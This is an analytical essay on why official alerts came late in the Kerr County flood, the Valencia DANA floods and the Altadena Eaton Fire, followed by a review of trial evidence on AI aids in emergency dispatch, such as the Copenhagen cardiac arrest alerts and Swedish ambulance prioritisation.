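Some people probably never saw the alert. The flood came at night on a holiday weekend, along a stretch of river with poor phone reception. Kerrville's mayor told reporters that the only weather alert he received that morning was a CodeRED message at 6 a.m. Tom Fahy, who lobbies for a union of weather service staff, called the disaster a failure of "the last mile of communication" (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Kerr County lacked 'last mile' warning to get NWS alerts to residents*, 2025). His members had an obvious interest in that explanation, but it fits the timeline. The official review records when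 forecasters sent the alerts, not how many phones received them, so it doesn't show how many people slept through the warning and how many read it and stayed where they were.

CodeRED alone wouldn't have warned everyone at risk. Kerr County has about 54,000 people, and its evacuation message reached 1,113 users. The message was meant only for the Hunt area, but many people at risk there were campers and tourists, who were less likely to have signed up.

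The wording was a problem too. The phone alert at 1:14 called the situation "dangerous and life-threatening" and told people not to travel unless they were fleeing an area subject to flooding or under an evacuation order. Someone in bed in a riverside cabin could easily have taken that as advice to stay put. At 4:03, the forecasters' full bulletin told people to "SEEK HIGHER GROUND NOW!", but the shorter phone version left that out and again told most people not to travel. CodeRED's message did tell people near the river to evacuate or get to high ground, but it reached fewer people than the phone alerts and went out later, after the river had flooded.

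Other people got the alerts but weren't worried because floods are common there, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). The weather office's labelling rule got the warning to phones at 1:14, but it may also have made people less likely to act on it. If every flash flood warning is at least the second-highest level, people can't use the level to tell an ordinary flood from an exceptional one.

### The decision at Camp Mystic

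The camp is the strongest counterexample to the idea that information or authority alone would have been enough. Dick Eastland, its co-executive director, had the authority to move the campers and was awake watching the weather. The camp had internet access, although its phone reception was unreliable.

About half an hour after the first warning, Eastland woke his son to help secure boats and equipment. Neither of them thought the cabins were in danger. Around 2:30, teenage counsellors ran to the office to say that water was coming into the two cabins nearest the river. The men decided that the water was running off a hillside and told the counsellors to put down towels. At about 3:00, after a guard by the river radioed that his guardhouse was flooding, Eastland began evacuating the cabins by car, a few cabins at a time. He died with the campers and counsellors in his vehicle when the flood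 swept it away.

The legislators concluded that all the campers could have walked the short distance to safer ground if the camp had told them to leave at any time between 1:14 and about 3:00. The camp had a loudspeaker system but didn't use it to order an evacuation. Its written emergency plan was for campers to stay in their cabins and wait for instructions, and phones were banned in the cabins. Another 39 adults were at the riverside camp, but none had an assigned role in an evacuation.

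Having someone awake with authority therefore isn't always enough, because that person can misjudge the danger. It would have been better here to follow a simple rule that everyone walks uphill when the weather service issues a flash flood warning for this stretch of river. The rule wouldn't have needed a computer. The state climatologist found only two summer flash flood warnings affecting the camp between October 2007 and the start of July 2025, so the rule would have woken the children needlessly at most twice. It would have been much harder to follow between 2002 and 2007, when there were warnings on 21 summer days.

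A machine could have followed that rule too, for example by setting off the loudspeakers. But one that relied on a river gauge would have failed the camp, because there was no gauge upstream of it. *Kerr County has new flood sirens* (Satija and Grunau, 2026) reports that an older warning system run by the local river authority had fallen into disrepair long before the flood. The gauge at Hunt sent its last reading at 5:10. Officials who want to automate an alert have to pay for instruments that keep working during the disaster they measure.

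### The flood of July 2026

Kerr County had another severe flood in July 2026. By then the county had a new coordinator, more river gauges, a public website showing their readings, and six sirens. The county judge woke at about 1:30 a.m. to a report of the rainfall, and the county sent the first of 59 phone alerts at 1:36, according to The Kerr County Lead's *Officials* (2026). Three of the sirens sounded. One person died in the county, and the sheriff said no emergency call went unanswered.

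Better preparation probably saved lives, but the two floods were too different for the death tolls to show how many. In 2025 most of the rain fell within three hours near the top of the river. In 2026 it fell over several days and across a much wider area, often in daylight, and the river near the camps didn't rise nearly as high. Fewer tourists were in town, and residents remembered the 2025 flood. The weather service said it hadn't changed its approach to issuing warnings.

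The county still relied on people to decide. About three weeks before the flood, its new coordinator had said he would sound the sirens himself, based on forecasts and gauge readings, and the detailed rules were still a "work in progress". A local official, Stuart Gross, told Satija and Grunau that a system wasn't "any good" if somebody had to push the button.

A private company, River Sentry, had installed sirens of the kind Gross wanted near a campground at Ingram, between Hunt and Kerrville. Axios' *Sirens put to work as Texas Hill Country again slammed with floods* (2026) quotes the company as saying that six of them went off automatically when they detected high water. They woke the campers and nearby residents, who left, and the county's dispatchers heard about it afterwards. The flood damaged or swept away three of the towers.

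## Information or authority: Valencia in 2024 and Altadena in 2025

In Kerr County, the officials who could have ordered an evacuation were asleep when the river rose. In the Spanish province of Valencia in October 2024 and the Californian community of Altadena in January 2025, the people in charge were awake and had been working together for hours before the crucial alerts went out. Their delays are therefore a better guide to whether officials lack information or fail to act on what they know.

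### Valencia, 29 October 2024

The storm that hit Valencia was what Spanish forecasters call a DANA, a pocket of cold air high in the atmosphere that breaks away from the main flow and can sit over one area for hours. The floods killed about 230 people. Most died when the Poio ravine, a normally dry channel, overflowed into the towns south of the city.

Spain's ES-Alert system can send a loud message to every phone in an area. The regional government was responsible for the flood plan, and its emergency committee, the Cecopi, met at 5 p.m. The senior regional politician there was Salomé Pradas, the minister for justice and the interior. The two senior technical officials were Jorge Suárez, the deputy director general of emergencies, and José Miguel Basset, who ran the provincial fire service.

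Most of what is known about the next three hours comes from witnesses in a criminal investigation led by a judge in the flooded town of Catarroja. She made Pradas a formal suspect in March 2025 and was still hearing witnesses that December. The witnesses spoke before any trial, and several had reason to blame someone else. Suárez's account comes from ARA's *A senior Emergency Services official claims...* (2025), which relied on people who were at the hearing. The entries for 6:57 and 7:08 come from a technician's testimony reported in ARA's *The technician who validated the DANA alert...*.

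| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:30 to 8 a.m. | The state weather agency raised its rain warning to red, the highest level |
| 2:30 p.m. | The mayor of Utiel, an inland town, phoned Basset for help because people were drowning |
| 5:15 and 5:38 | Suárez proposed a phone alert, by his account |
| 5:45 | He had a draft that told people to move higher in their homes, by his account |
| 6:00 | Pradas suspended the video link to state agencies for an hour, by Suárez's account |
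| From about 6:00 | The Poio ravine overflowed |
| 6:38 | The message was ready to send, but Pradas and two senior officials stopped it, by Suárez's account |
| 6:43 | The river basin authority emailed the emergency service about the extraordinary flow in the Poio |
| 6:57 | The head of the emergency service's analysis unit told a technician that the alert would go out |
| 7:08 | Officials postponed it so that they could send it to the whole province |
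| 8:11 | The first alert told people to avoid travel |
| 8:57 | A second alert told people to stay at home and in higher places |

### Waiting for the minister

Rodrigo E., one of the technicians who prepared the alert, gave the most direct evidence that staff waited for permission to send it. He testified that Pradas had told them to send nothing until she confirmed it, according to ARA's *A technician, regarding the DANA alert*.

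Basset's testimony to a parliamentary inquiry fits that account. In the transcript published by the Congreso de los Diputados (2026), the lower house of Spain's parliament, he agreed that the technical officials had settled on a text by about 6:00 or 6:15. Asked why the alert then took two more hours, he said he didn't know, because staff activated it outside the meeting room.

Suárez gave the judge several reasons. He said that Pradas and her colleagues wanted to tell the mayors first, and that she doubted she had the legal power to confine people to their homes. She therefore wanted the message to ask people to avoid travel, rather than make a firmer request to suspend it. He also said that she and another politician asked for changes to the spelling and style, such as removing the accent from "València".

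Pradas denies that any of this held up the alert. Her lawyers say confinement was discussed while the message was being prepared, and the draft provided for warning the mayors. She says she first saw a draft shortly before 7:00. If she is right, most of the first hour's delay happened before the decision reached her.

Suárez also blames Basset for some of the delay. He says Basset feared that the alert would alarm people and make them flee their towns, and asked for experts to review the text. Disaster sociologists have long argued that officials overestimate public panic, though people driving onto flooded roads would have been in danger. Basset told the inquiry that Suárez's first proposal hadn't convinced the meeting and that, because a message was urgent, Basset prepared another himself.

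Whichever account is correct, officials spent much of the evening on questions they could have settled months earlier. Lawyers could have decided whether a minister may tell people to stay at home, and a committee could have agreed on the wording and on whether to tell mayors before or after the public. Authorizing a computer to send the alert would have forced officials to settle these questions in advance, because someone would have had to write the message first.

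If the rule had been to alert every phone in the affected area when a red warning was issued, the message would have gone out more than 12 hours earlier. That alert wouldn't have told anyone which ravine would flood, because a red rain warning covers a large area, and some people who stayed at home in the morning might have gone out by evening. But they would have known that the day was dangerous, and a later alert would have confirmed it.

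The officials also seem to have been unfamiliar with the tool. Diari València's *Head of Civil Protection Confirms Central Government Requested Es-Alert for DANA* reports the testimony of the official who ran civil protection at the central government's office in Valencia. At about 6:25, a colleague in Madrid phoned to ask why nobody had sent an alert. She said the call was a relief because she hadn't known how they would notify the public, and they had never used the system. Yet Suárez says he had proposed using it more than an hour earlier. A drill in sending alerts would probably have helped the officials more than a new program.

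### The ravine that nobody was watching

While officials argued over the alert, most of them were thinking about the Forata reservoir on the River Magro, whose dam they feared would fail. The drafts of the alert were about Forata too. According to Suárez and other witnesses, the meeting learned how bad the flooding on the Poio was only after 7:00, when images and calls from mayors began to arrive.

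The information was available before then. The emergency number received 2,438 calls between 5:00 and 6:00 p.m., even though a fault had disabled 30 of its 120 lines. The river basin authority published its readings online in real time, but a technician testified that nobody was assigned to watch the ravines. Firefighters had monitored the ravines in person until about 2:30 p.m.

The basin authority's email arrived at 6:43. Rodrigo E. testified that he entered it in the computer system but told no one senior, because he didn't know how much water the ravine could hold and couldn't judge the figures. There was also no procedure for interrupting the Cecopi, and he had a lot of other work. His superior, Juan Ramón Cuevas, gave as another reason that five people from the basin authority were already in the meeting. But the email came during the hour when Pradas had suspended the video link, so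 those five would have been cut off if they had joined by video, as other state representatives had.

A coordination aid could have dealt with much of this. A program can compare a ravine's flow with its capacity, which Rodrigo E. couldn't do, and plot thousands of calls on a map in a few minutes. Getting the result to the Cecopi would have been harder, because someone would have had to delegate a little authority to the program beforehand by allowing its automatic warnings to interrupt the meeting.

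The lack of information also affects how much difference a faster decision would have made. If Pradas had approved the alert at 6:15 and it had gone only to places below the Forata dam, it would have missed many of the people in the Poio's path. But the civil protection official testified that the first message was also meant for l'Horta Sud, the district where the Poio did most of its damage, and would have told people to go to higher floors. If so, people there would have received the right advice about two hours before they received any alert, even though the message was prompted by concern about the dam.

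The alert sent at 8:11 was worse than Suárez's draft. Someone who read it and stayed on a ground floor would have followed its advice and still been in danger. The advice to move higher came 46 minutes later.

### The alert of September 2025

Eleven months later, on 28 September 2025, officials used the same phone system before a storm arrived. They sent the alert at 3:28 p.m., soon after the weather agency declared a red warning, according to ARA's *The DANA judge wants to compare the last ES-Alert shipment* (2025). The judge asked the emergency department for a report on the alert.

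The phone system could therefore deliver a prompt warning, and a region didn't need AI to issue one. The case is weaker evidence that human approval is fast enough in general, because after so many deaths officials had strong reason to fear a late alert more than a needless one. That fear may fade over ten quiet years. A written rule would last longer, unless it was repealed after a few false alarms.

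### Altadena, 7 to 8 January 2025

Altadena lies at the foot of the mountains north of Pasadena, in Los Angeles County. The Eaton Fire started east of Altadena on the evening of 7 January 2025, while the Palisades Fire was burning on the other side of the county. The Eaton Fire killed 19 people, all but one of them in west Altadena, the area west of Lake Avenue.

A unified command led by the fire and sheriff's departments chose which zones to evacuate and told the county's Office of Emergency Management, which sent the alerts. Most of the times below come from Los Angeles County's extracts from a review by the consultancy McChrystal Group. The times of the late-evening call and texts come from the firm's *Amendment to After-Action Review of Alert Notification Systems and Evacuation Policies* (2026).

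| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6:45 p.m. | Wind grounded all aircraft, including those that could have tracked the fire |
| 7:26 | The command ordered the first evacuations |
| 10:50 | Callers had begun to report fire west of Lake Avenue |
| 11:23 | Fire staff in Altadena phoned the command, then sent texts at 11:30 and 11:32 |
| 12:55 a.m. | The first confirmed building fire west of Lake Avenue |
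| 2:18 | A crew reported by radio that the fire was moving west along the foothills |
| About 3:00 | The command told the emergency office to send more evacuation orders |
| 3:25 | West Altadena received an evacuation order |
| After 5:00 | The main fire front crossed Lake Avenue |

### What happened to the suggestion before midnight

In McChrystal Group's September 2025 review, fire staff in Altadena recalled suggesting shortly before midnight that the foothills be evacuated as far west as La Cañada because of the high winds. Staff at the command did not remember the suggestion and said the fire wasn't moving that way at the time. LAist's *After-Action Report Finds 'Outdated, Unclear and Contradictory' Alerts Hampered Eaton Fire Evacuations* (2025) described a delay of hours between the suggestion and the alert.

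If that was right, Altadena would be one of the clearest cases for giving more authority to people at the scene. They had seen the danger and proposed the right action, but more than three hours passed before anyone with the power to order it did.

Then a second consultancy, Citygate Associates, found the two text messages. They included a request for evacuations "all along the foothill" but named only two zones, both already under evacuation orders and both in Sierra Madre, a city on the opposite side of the fire from La Cañada. McChrystal Group held another interview and amended the passage in May 2026. According to the new version, the texts don't confirm any discussion of evacuating from Altadena to La Cañada. The amendment didn't change the review's findings or recommendations.

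The fire department, which had commissioned the Citygate investigation, drew a stronger conclusion from it. Its release, *County of Los Angeles Fire Department Releases Independent Investigation Findings* (2026), said that the messages concerned worsening conditions in Sierra Madre, not Altadena, and that the command hadn't delayed the orders for west Altadena.

The texts are better evidence than memories from months later, but they don't record what people said during the phone call. The amended review still reports that the field staff recall suggesting the wider evacuation. They may have made the suggestion aloud and then written down only the most urgent zones. Nobody has established that the command ignored a warning about west Altadena, so the episode is weak evidence for either side.

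### Was the order late?

According to LAist's *New report on Eaton Fire evacuation alerts finds 'no failure' by officials*, Citygate found that commanders were fighting the fire "blind to its movements". The investigators concluded that crews were focused on the eastern side, where the fire had first spread, and that fallen power lines probably caused the reports of fire west of Lake Avenue before 1 a.m. Zaire Calvin, whose sister died in the fire, called the findings a "slap in the face" and wanted details of any mistakes.

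Much of the disagreement is about what counts as the fire's arrival. Citygate put the main front's crossing of Lake Avenue at about 5:15, and by that measure the order gave residents nearly two hours of lead time. But the first confirmed building fire there was at 12:55, two and a half hours before the order. Embers can carry a fire far ahead of its front, so residents can be in danger well before the front arrives. A Los Angeles Times article carried by ArcaMax criticised McChrystal Group for relying on the satellite outline of the front despite earlier spot fires.

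The Fire Safety Research Institute, which studied the fires at the governor's request, recorded the fire spreading west as early as 9:30 p.m., almost six hours before west Altadena received any alert, according to the Los Angeles Times. MyNewsLA's *Audit Finds Delayed Alerts in Palisades, Eaton Fires* (2026) reports that the state auditor found nine groups of zones in the Eaton Fire that received phone alerts only once the fire was within half a mile or had already arrived. All 19 deaths happened in those zones, but the auditors didn't establish that late alerts caused any of them.

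The evacuation order therefore came before the fire front arrived but after the embers did. Since embers were setting houses alight, their arrival is the better measure of whether residents had enough time.

### How much was authority and how much was information

McChrystal Group's *After Action Review of Alerts and Evacuations* (2025) attributes the county's difficulties to "gaps in decision authority and process clarity" and a shortage of resources. It found that county policies conflicted on who could decide on evacuation warnings and orders, that departments lacked situational awareness, and that they used tools that didn't connect with each other. Supporters of either automated authority or coordination aids can cite these findings.

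The timeline better supports the second explanation. Between 1:12 and 3:00, the emergency office received no instruction to send alerts for the Eaton Fire because the fire department believed it had already covered every area at risk. Nobody in the published accounts was waiting for approval during that time. When the command heard over the radio at 2:18 that the fire was moving west, it began considering more zones.

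But a coordination aid would have needed information about the fire. With no aircraft flying, a common operating picture could have shown every agency the same gap in that information. Satellites were the best alternative. The fire department has since adopted FireGuard, a National Guard satellite programme whose images McChrystal Group later used to trace the fire front, and is testing another service that detects spreading embers. The department also supports assigning one specialist to gather intelligence during difficult fires.

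Unclear authority may have mattered more after 2:18. The command took about 42 minutes to decide on the new zones, and the alert took another 25 to go out. Citygate called the command's response immediate, but 67 minutes is a long time for someone in the fire's path. A plan that let the command approve a prepared group of zones with one instruction could have shortened both steps. Some of the 42 minutes may also have been spent locating the fire, but the published accounts don't show how much.

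A rule could also have helped, even if no one knew where the fire was. The areas just east of Lake Avenue received evacuation orders early in the evening. If the county had automatically sent a warning (the milder message to get ready to leave) to every zone next to one under an order, residents of the nearest streets in west Altadena would have received it about eight hours before their evacuation order. West Altadena never got a warning. Such a rule would alarm many people whose homes never burn, and some would leave early and add to the traffic. But a warning is much less disruptive than an evacuation, and losing all the aircraft was a good reason to accept more false alarms.

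An AI acting on its own judgement might have spotted the danger from the emergency calls at 10:50, but it might have been right by accident. None of the addresses from those calls appears in the state's record of damaged buildings, and if Citygate is correct about the power lines, a system that acted on such reports would raise many false alarms on windy nights. Without aircraft or better satellite data, the AI would have had little more information than the commanders.

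Short staffing and communication failures caused further problems that faster decisions would not have solved. The sheriff's department had more than 900 vacancies and too few vehicles to cover every neighbourhood, and the emergency office had 37 full-time staff, compared with more than 200 in New York City. Power cuts shut down phone masts, and social media posts saying "The fire is moving east" led some people west of Lake Avenue to think they were safe. The state auditor found that most of those killed in the Eaton and Palisades fires were over 50 or had potential disabilities. Many of them may have needed a lift more than an earlier message, and although a program could match buses to care homes, it would still need people to drive them.

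### The delays in all three disasters

The table compares the main delays in Valencia, Altadena and Kerr County. Some of the delays overlap, so adding them together doesn't give the total delay.

| Delay | Length | Main cause | AI that could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Kerr County:** no local evacuation request after the first flash flood warning | 188 minutes | Missing authority, because officials were asleep and nobody stood in for them | Automated authority |
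| **Kerr County:** approved message not sent | 17 or 38 minutes | Lack of staff | Coordination aid |
| **Kerr County:** river flood warning for Kerrville not sent to phones | 121 minutes until another warning reached phones | Failure to reach the public | Automated authority with a different rule |
| **Valencia:** command centre unaware of the Poio's overflow | About an hour | Missing information | Coordination aid |
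| **Valencia:** text agreed but no alert sent | About two hours | Missing authority, on testimony that Pradas disputes, then missing information that forced a redraft | Automated authority for the first part, a coordination aid for the second |
| **Valencia:** no advice to move higher until the second alert | 46 minutes | Failure to reach the public with the right advice | Automated authority with agreed wording |
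| **Altadena:** first confirmed building fire to the report of westward spread | 83 minutes | Missing information | Coordination aid, if it had satellite data |
| **Altadena:** report of westward spread to a decision | About 42 minutes | Probably both missing information and unclear authority | Coordination aid or automated authority |
| **Altadena:** decision to alert | About 25 minutes | Unclear, possibly lack of staff | Coordination aid |

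The longest delays in Kerr County and Valencia came from a lack of authority, while the longest in Altadena came from a lack of information. Most of the disputes over authority involved a decision that someone could have delegated to an officer on duty, so they support giving an automated system that authority only where no such officer would be available or willing to act.

None of the delays in the table called for an AI that acts on its own. Such an AI could have helped most in Valencia, where it could have read the calls and the river data, concluded that the ravine was a greater danger than the dam, and warned the towns below. But a good display would have shown Suárez the same facts, and he wanted to send an alert. With that display and the authority to send the message, he could probably have given the same warning a few minutes later. Autonomous action would have had a clear advantage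 only if everyone in his position was too overloaded to look at the display.

### Why after-action reviews can mislead

Investigators studied these three disasters because the response went badly, so the cases can't show how often human approval causes a late alert. Suppose officials in some region approve 100 alerts, and 97 go out on time and 3 go out late. An investigator who studies only the late alerts will find that a person had to approve each one, but that was also true of the 97 sent on time. The investigator will also miss any false alarms that officials prevented.

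Investigators also know what happened later. The calls from west of Lake Avenue at 10:50 stand out now because people later died there, but at the time they were a few reports among many, and most of the crews' evidence pointed east. An email about one ravine also looks obvious in an inquiry, where nobody has to find it among thousands of calls. Any estimate of what an AI would have noticed has the same problem, because the person making it already knows which message mattered.

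The purpose of an investigation affects what it finds. The judge in Catarroja must determine whether particular people committed crimes, so much of the testimony she hears is about who stopped the alert. In Los Angeles, the county's supervisors commissioned a review from McChrystal Group, and LA County says such reviews are not meant to "investigate or assign blame". The fire department commissioned the inquiry into its own decisions. Reviews like these are more likely to produce findings about technology and staffing. The available evidence may therefore overstate the failure of authority in Valencia and understate it in Altadena. California's attorney general has opened a separate investigation into the county's response, which may correct some of this.

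The Fire Safety Research Institute's review drew on interviews with nearly 300 people from 22 agencies, but its researchers acknowledged that some agencies hadn't provided complete information and that some records were sparse, according to Becker (2026), in *No single failure explains the devastation of the LA fires, report finds*. They also warned against looking for a single culprit. Their final report has 175 findings, according to the institute's *Read the Full Incident Analysis of the January 2025 Southern California Fires*, so the table simplifies by giving each delay one main cause.

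Findings that recur across many disasters are more trustworthy than those of any one review. Reports commissioned by counties across California have found severe coordination problems and missing evacuation alerts, including after the Tubbs Fire in 2017 and the Camp Fire in 2018. "We have to work really hard to continue ignoring the patterns here," Art Botterell, a former state emergency official, said in an article published by FireRescue1. But the responses to those fires were also failures, and reports on less well-known emergencies are often missing. California's auditor found that the state's emergency office had completed only eight after-action reports for the 65 emergencies that governors proclaimed between 2014 and 2018, according to LAist.

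## What coordination aids have been shown to achieve

In several of the delays in Kerr County, Valencia and Altadena, somebody lacked information that a coordination aid might have supplied. That information would have helped only if it had changed what people did. A program could correctly flag a flooding ravine and still save nobody if the duty officer ignored the warning or was already about to send the alert.

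The best evidence for a coordination aid is a measured change in what responders did or what happened to the people they were helping. Accuracy on stored images or recorded calls is weaker evidence, and a company's description of its own product is weaker still. Most of the good evidence comes from ambulance services, which handle enough emergencies for researchers to run trials.

### Finding the damage

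After a hurricane, drone teams can bring back more pictures than anyone has time to look through. In 2025, Thomas Manzini, Priyankari Perali and Robin Murphy described a program that sorts buildings in drone images by how badly the storm damaged them. They trained it on more than 21,000 labelled buildings, and responders used it after Hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024. It assessed 415 buildings in about 18 minutes.

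That result comes from real disasters, and few people could work as fast. But it measures the speed of one step. Someone still had to fly the drone and get the pictures to a computer, and we can't tell from the number of buildings assessed whether anyone sent a crew to a different street.

A program's errors are harder to measure than its speed, because researchers usually check its output against labels that people made from pictures, and those labels can be wrong. Manzini, Murphy and colleagues compared the labels for 15,814 buildings that both satellites and drones had photographed after three earlier hurricanes. The two sets disagreed for 29% of the buildings, and the satellite labels understated the damage by at least a fifth. A program could match the satellite labels perfectly and still miss many wrecked houses.

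A system that is highly accurate in the laboratory can still raise many false alarms in the field. *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios* (Domfeh and Dancy, 2025) reviews 51 studies of people working with AI in disasters and collects accuracy figures ranging from 73% for sorting disaster videos on YouTube to 99% for detecting wildfires.

Suppose cameras take 10,000 pictures of a forest in a day and ten of them show a new fire. A detector that is right 99% of the time, whether or not a picture shows a fire, would probably find all ten. It would also raise about 100 false alarms, so about ten out of eleven alerts would be wrong. The detector could still be very useful, since checking 110 pictures is much easier than checking 10,000, but an alert alone would be a poor reason to send out a fire crew.

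### Sorting messages and answering calls

AIDR, one of the systems in Domfeh and Dancy's review, sorts social media posts during a disaster. Volunteers label a few posts, the program learns from them, and the volunteers label more to improve it. After an earthquake in Pakistan, the program had an AUC of 80%, which means it would rank a random relevant post above a random irrelevant one four times out of five.

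That score is good enough for moving useful posts towards the top of a list, but not for deleting the ones at the bottom. It doesn't measure whether a rescuer reached anyone because of a post. Domfeh and Dancy add that the method needs a steady supply of volunteers, who get tired of labelling.

Emergency calls are harder to process than posts because a program first has to transcribe them. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) found 18 studies of AI in ambulance call centres published since 2021. On recorded calls from Brazil, the best of three speech-recognition programs made about 42 errors per hundred words. On simulated French calls, training a program on similar speech reduced errors to about 16 per hundred words. Real calls may be harder to transcribe than simulated ones because the caller may be crying, whispering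 or standing next to a siren.

Other researchers have tested AI on the judgements that come after transcription. GPT-4o Mini, a small language model, agreed with paramedics 76.5% of the time about which of several ambulance requests was most urgent. Agreement rose to 93.8% when the paramedics were unanimous, so many of the disagreements were over cases that also divided the experts. In another study, language-model agents gave appropriate advice in 91% of simulated calls. Developers have since released much better models, so these figures would probably be higher today.

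A call centre cannot predict from any of these results what would happen if it installed the software. Lee and colleagues found only two randomised trials. Such trials assign the tool by chance, so any difference in outcomes is likely to come from the tool itself.

### The Copenhagen trial

A person whose heart stops outside hospital will usually die within minutes unless someone starts CPR (cardiopulmonary resuscitation), mainly chest compressions that keep blood moving. The dispatcher has to work out what has happened from a frightened caller's description, then talk the caller through CPR. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested whether software could help dispatchers in Copenhagen recognise more of these cases.

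Every second during a call, the software used everything said so far to estimate the probability of a cardiac arrest. If the estimate passed a fixed threshold, an alert could appear on the dispatcher's main screen. The dispatchers, who were nurses and paramedics, were free to ignore it. If they accepted it, they were instructed to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor immediately.

The trial ran for 16 months from September 2018. Each time the software flagged a possible cardiac arrest, a random-number generator determined whether the dispatcher saw the alert. The researchers later used the national cardiac arrest register to identify which patients had had one. They also excluded some calls, such as those where someone had started CPR before phoning, which left 654 patients.

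| | Alert shown (318 patients) | Alert hidden (336 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the cardiac arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time to recognise it | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher started CPR instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

The alerts made no clear difference. Dispatchers who saw them recognised 2.6 percentage points more of the cardiac arrests, but that difference could easily be due to chance, and they did not recognise arrests any faster.

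Yet the software was better than the dispatchers at spotting cardiac arrests. It detected 85.0% of the arrests in the 169,049 calls it processed, compared with 77.5% for the dispatchers. In the trial, its alerts came about 20 seconds before the dispatchers recognized the arrest. It also detected 54 arrests that the dispatchers missed. The alert was hidden from them in 32 of those cases and shown on their screens in the other 22.

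### Why good advice went to waste

Only 17.8% of the calls the software flagged were cardiac arrests, while 55.8% of the dispatchers' own suspicions were correct. As with the forest cameras, false alerts outnumbered correct ones because real cases were rare. Only 1,110 of the 169,049 calls were about cardiac arrests. The software detected 85% of those, which gives about 940 correct alerts. It wrongly flagged just 2.6% of the remaining 168,000 calls, but that gives nearly 4,400 false ones.

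A dispatcher who learns that more than four in five alerts are false has good reason to trust her own judgment of a call. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that the software also didn't explain its alerts, so dispatchers couldn't tell which ones deserved more attention. Blomberg and colleagues thought in hindsight that they should have trained the dispatchers more.

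The trial's design also limited how much the software could help. It included only calls where the software had raised an alert, and dispatchers who were not shown the alert still recognised 90.5% of those cardiac arrests. Even if the alerts had led dispatchers to recognise every cardiac arrest, the gain would have been only 9.5 percentage points, yet the researchers had chosen the number of patients to detect a difference of ten. A rough calculation from their figures suggests that the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of about two percentage points to a gain of about seven. The trial is therefore good evidence against a large benefit from these alerts, but weak evidence against a small one.

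Supporters of automated authority can use the same figures to argue that, if dispatchers don't act on good advice, the call centre could send an ambulance whenever the software raises an alert, without asking them. Blomberg and colleagues calculated that if dispatchers had followed every alert, crews would have made 1,519 more emergency journeys over the 16 months, an increase of 2.7%. Dispatchers would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests, with about 28 extra journeys for each.

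By the earlier calculation about acting before being sure, this looks worthwhile for a city with ambulances to spare, but much less so on a night when every ambulance is out. Besides sending an ambulance, the dispatcher has to tell the caller that the patient's heart has stopped and explain how to start chest compressions, so someone would still have to believe the alert unless the software gave those instructions too.

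People can also make the opposite mistake and accept bad advice. Domfeh and Dancy describe an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which participants saw an AI's prediction before giving their own answer. When the prediction was wrong, participants disagreed with it 48% of the time if they had 10 seconds to decide and 67% of the time if they had 25 seconds. The researchers suggested giving people more time when the AI's confidence is low. An emergency call centre can't always do that, so a dispatcher's approval is likely to be a weaker check in a crisis than at quieter times.

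### Choosing who gets the next ambulance

The other trial in Lee and colleagues' review had a better result. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, tested software at two call centres in central Sweden, which sometimes had several patients waiting and only one ambulance free. All the patients were low-priority, meaning a nurse had judged that they didn't need an ambulance with lights and sirens.

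When an ambulance became free, the dispatcher selected the waiting patients on screen and pressed a button. About half the time, the software marked the patient it rated most at risk; otherwise it showed nothing. Either way, the dispatcher talked to the nurses who had taken the calls and then chose. The researchers counted a choice as correct if the ambulance went to the patient whose pulse, breathing and other vital signs turned out to be the worst or tied for worst.

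Dispatchers made the correct choice 68.3% of the time with the software's advice and 62.5% without it. Choosing at random would have been correct 55.7% of the time. Dispatchers therefore beat chance by about 7 percentage points on their own, and the software added about 6 more.

Unlike the dispatchers in Copenhagen, these dispatchers mostly followed the advice. They chose the patient the software recommended 80.9% of the time when they could see the recommendation and 54.0% when they couldn't. The advice seems to have changed about a quarter of their decisions. Spangler and colleagues estimate that the dispatchers would have been correct 72.2% of the time if they had always followed it.

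The two trials' results may differ because of when the advice appeared and how often it was wrong. In Sweden, dispatchers pressed a button to ask for help when they already had to choose between patients. In Copenhagen, alerts appeared while dispatchers were trying to listen to a caller, and most of the alerts were false. No trial has compared the two designs directly, and the dispatchers also differed in other ways. But a county buying software for its emergency operations centre would benefit from finding out when the advice will appear and how often it will be wrong, as well as how accurate the program is overall.

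The Swedish result is fragile. Spangler and colleagues stopped at 1,245 cases instead of the planned 1,500 because one of them needed to include the trial in a doctoral thesis. The improvement barely reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, and they acknowledge that filling in the missing data again with different random numbers could put it on either side of that threshold.

Some dispatchers may also have tried to get around the random assignment by entering the same patients again when the software showed them nothing. This would suggest that they valued the software, but it would also make the comparison less reliable. Lee and colleagues judged the trial to be at high risk of bias and had some concerns about the Copenhagen trial.

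Vital signs are also only an indirect measure of how patients fare, and the trial doesn't show that anyone survived because an ambulance went to them first.

### Calling volunteers to a cardiac arrest

Apps that summon trained volunteers have the most evidence of any form of resource matching. A nearby volunteer may reach a patient before the ambulance does, start CPR and perhaps use a defibrillator. Many public buildings have these devices, which give the heart an electric shock to restore its normal rhythm.

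Mattias Ringh and colleagues ran an early trial in Stockholm in 2012 and 2013, with 9,828 volunteers. When dispatchers sent an ambulance to a suspected cardiac arrest, a computer looked for volunteers whose phones were within 500 metres of the patient, according to Healio's *CPR before EMS arrival beneficial, cellphone dispatch of laypersons effective* (2015). In about half of the cases, chosen at random, it didn't alert them. *Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, a review of ways to reduce delays in treatment, reports that patients received CPR from a bystander before the emergency services arrived in 62% of cases with an alert and 48% without. This means about one alert in seven led to CPR that the patient wouldn't otherwise have had.

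The trial showed a change in what people did, which is better evidence than any accuracy score. But it mainly measured CPR rather than survival.

A later Swedish trial, *Effect of Smartphone Dispatch of Volunteer Responders on Automated External Defibrillators* (Berglund, Hollenberg and colleagues, 2023), compared volunteers whom the app told to fetch a defibrillator on the way with volunteers whom it sent straight to the patient. The instruction made no difference. According to Karolinska Institutet (2022), where several of the researchers work, volunteers in both groups used a defibrillator in about a third of cases and gave CPR in almost half. The researchers think that many volunteers had a defibrillator close at hand and decided for themselves whether to fetch it.

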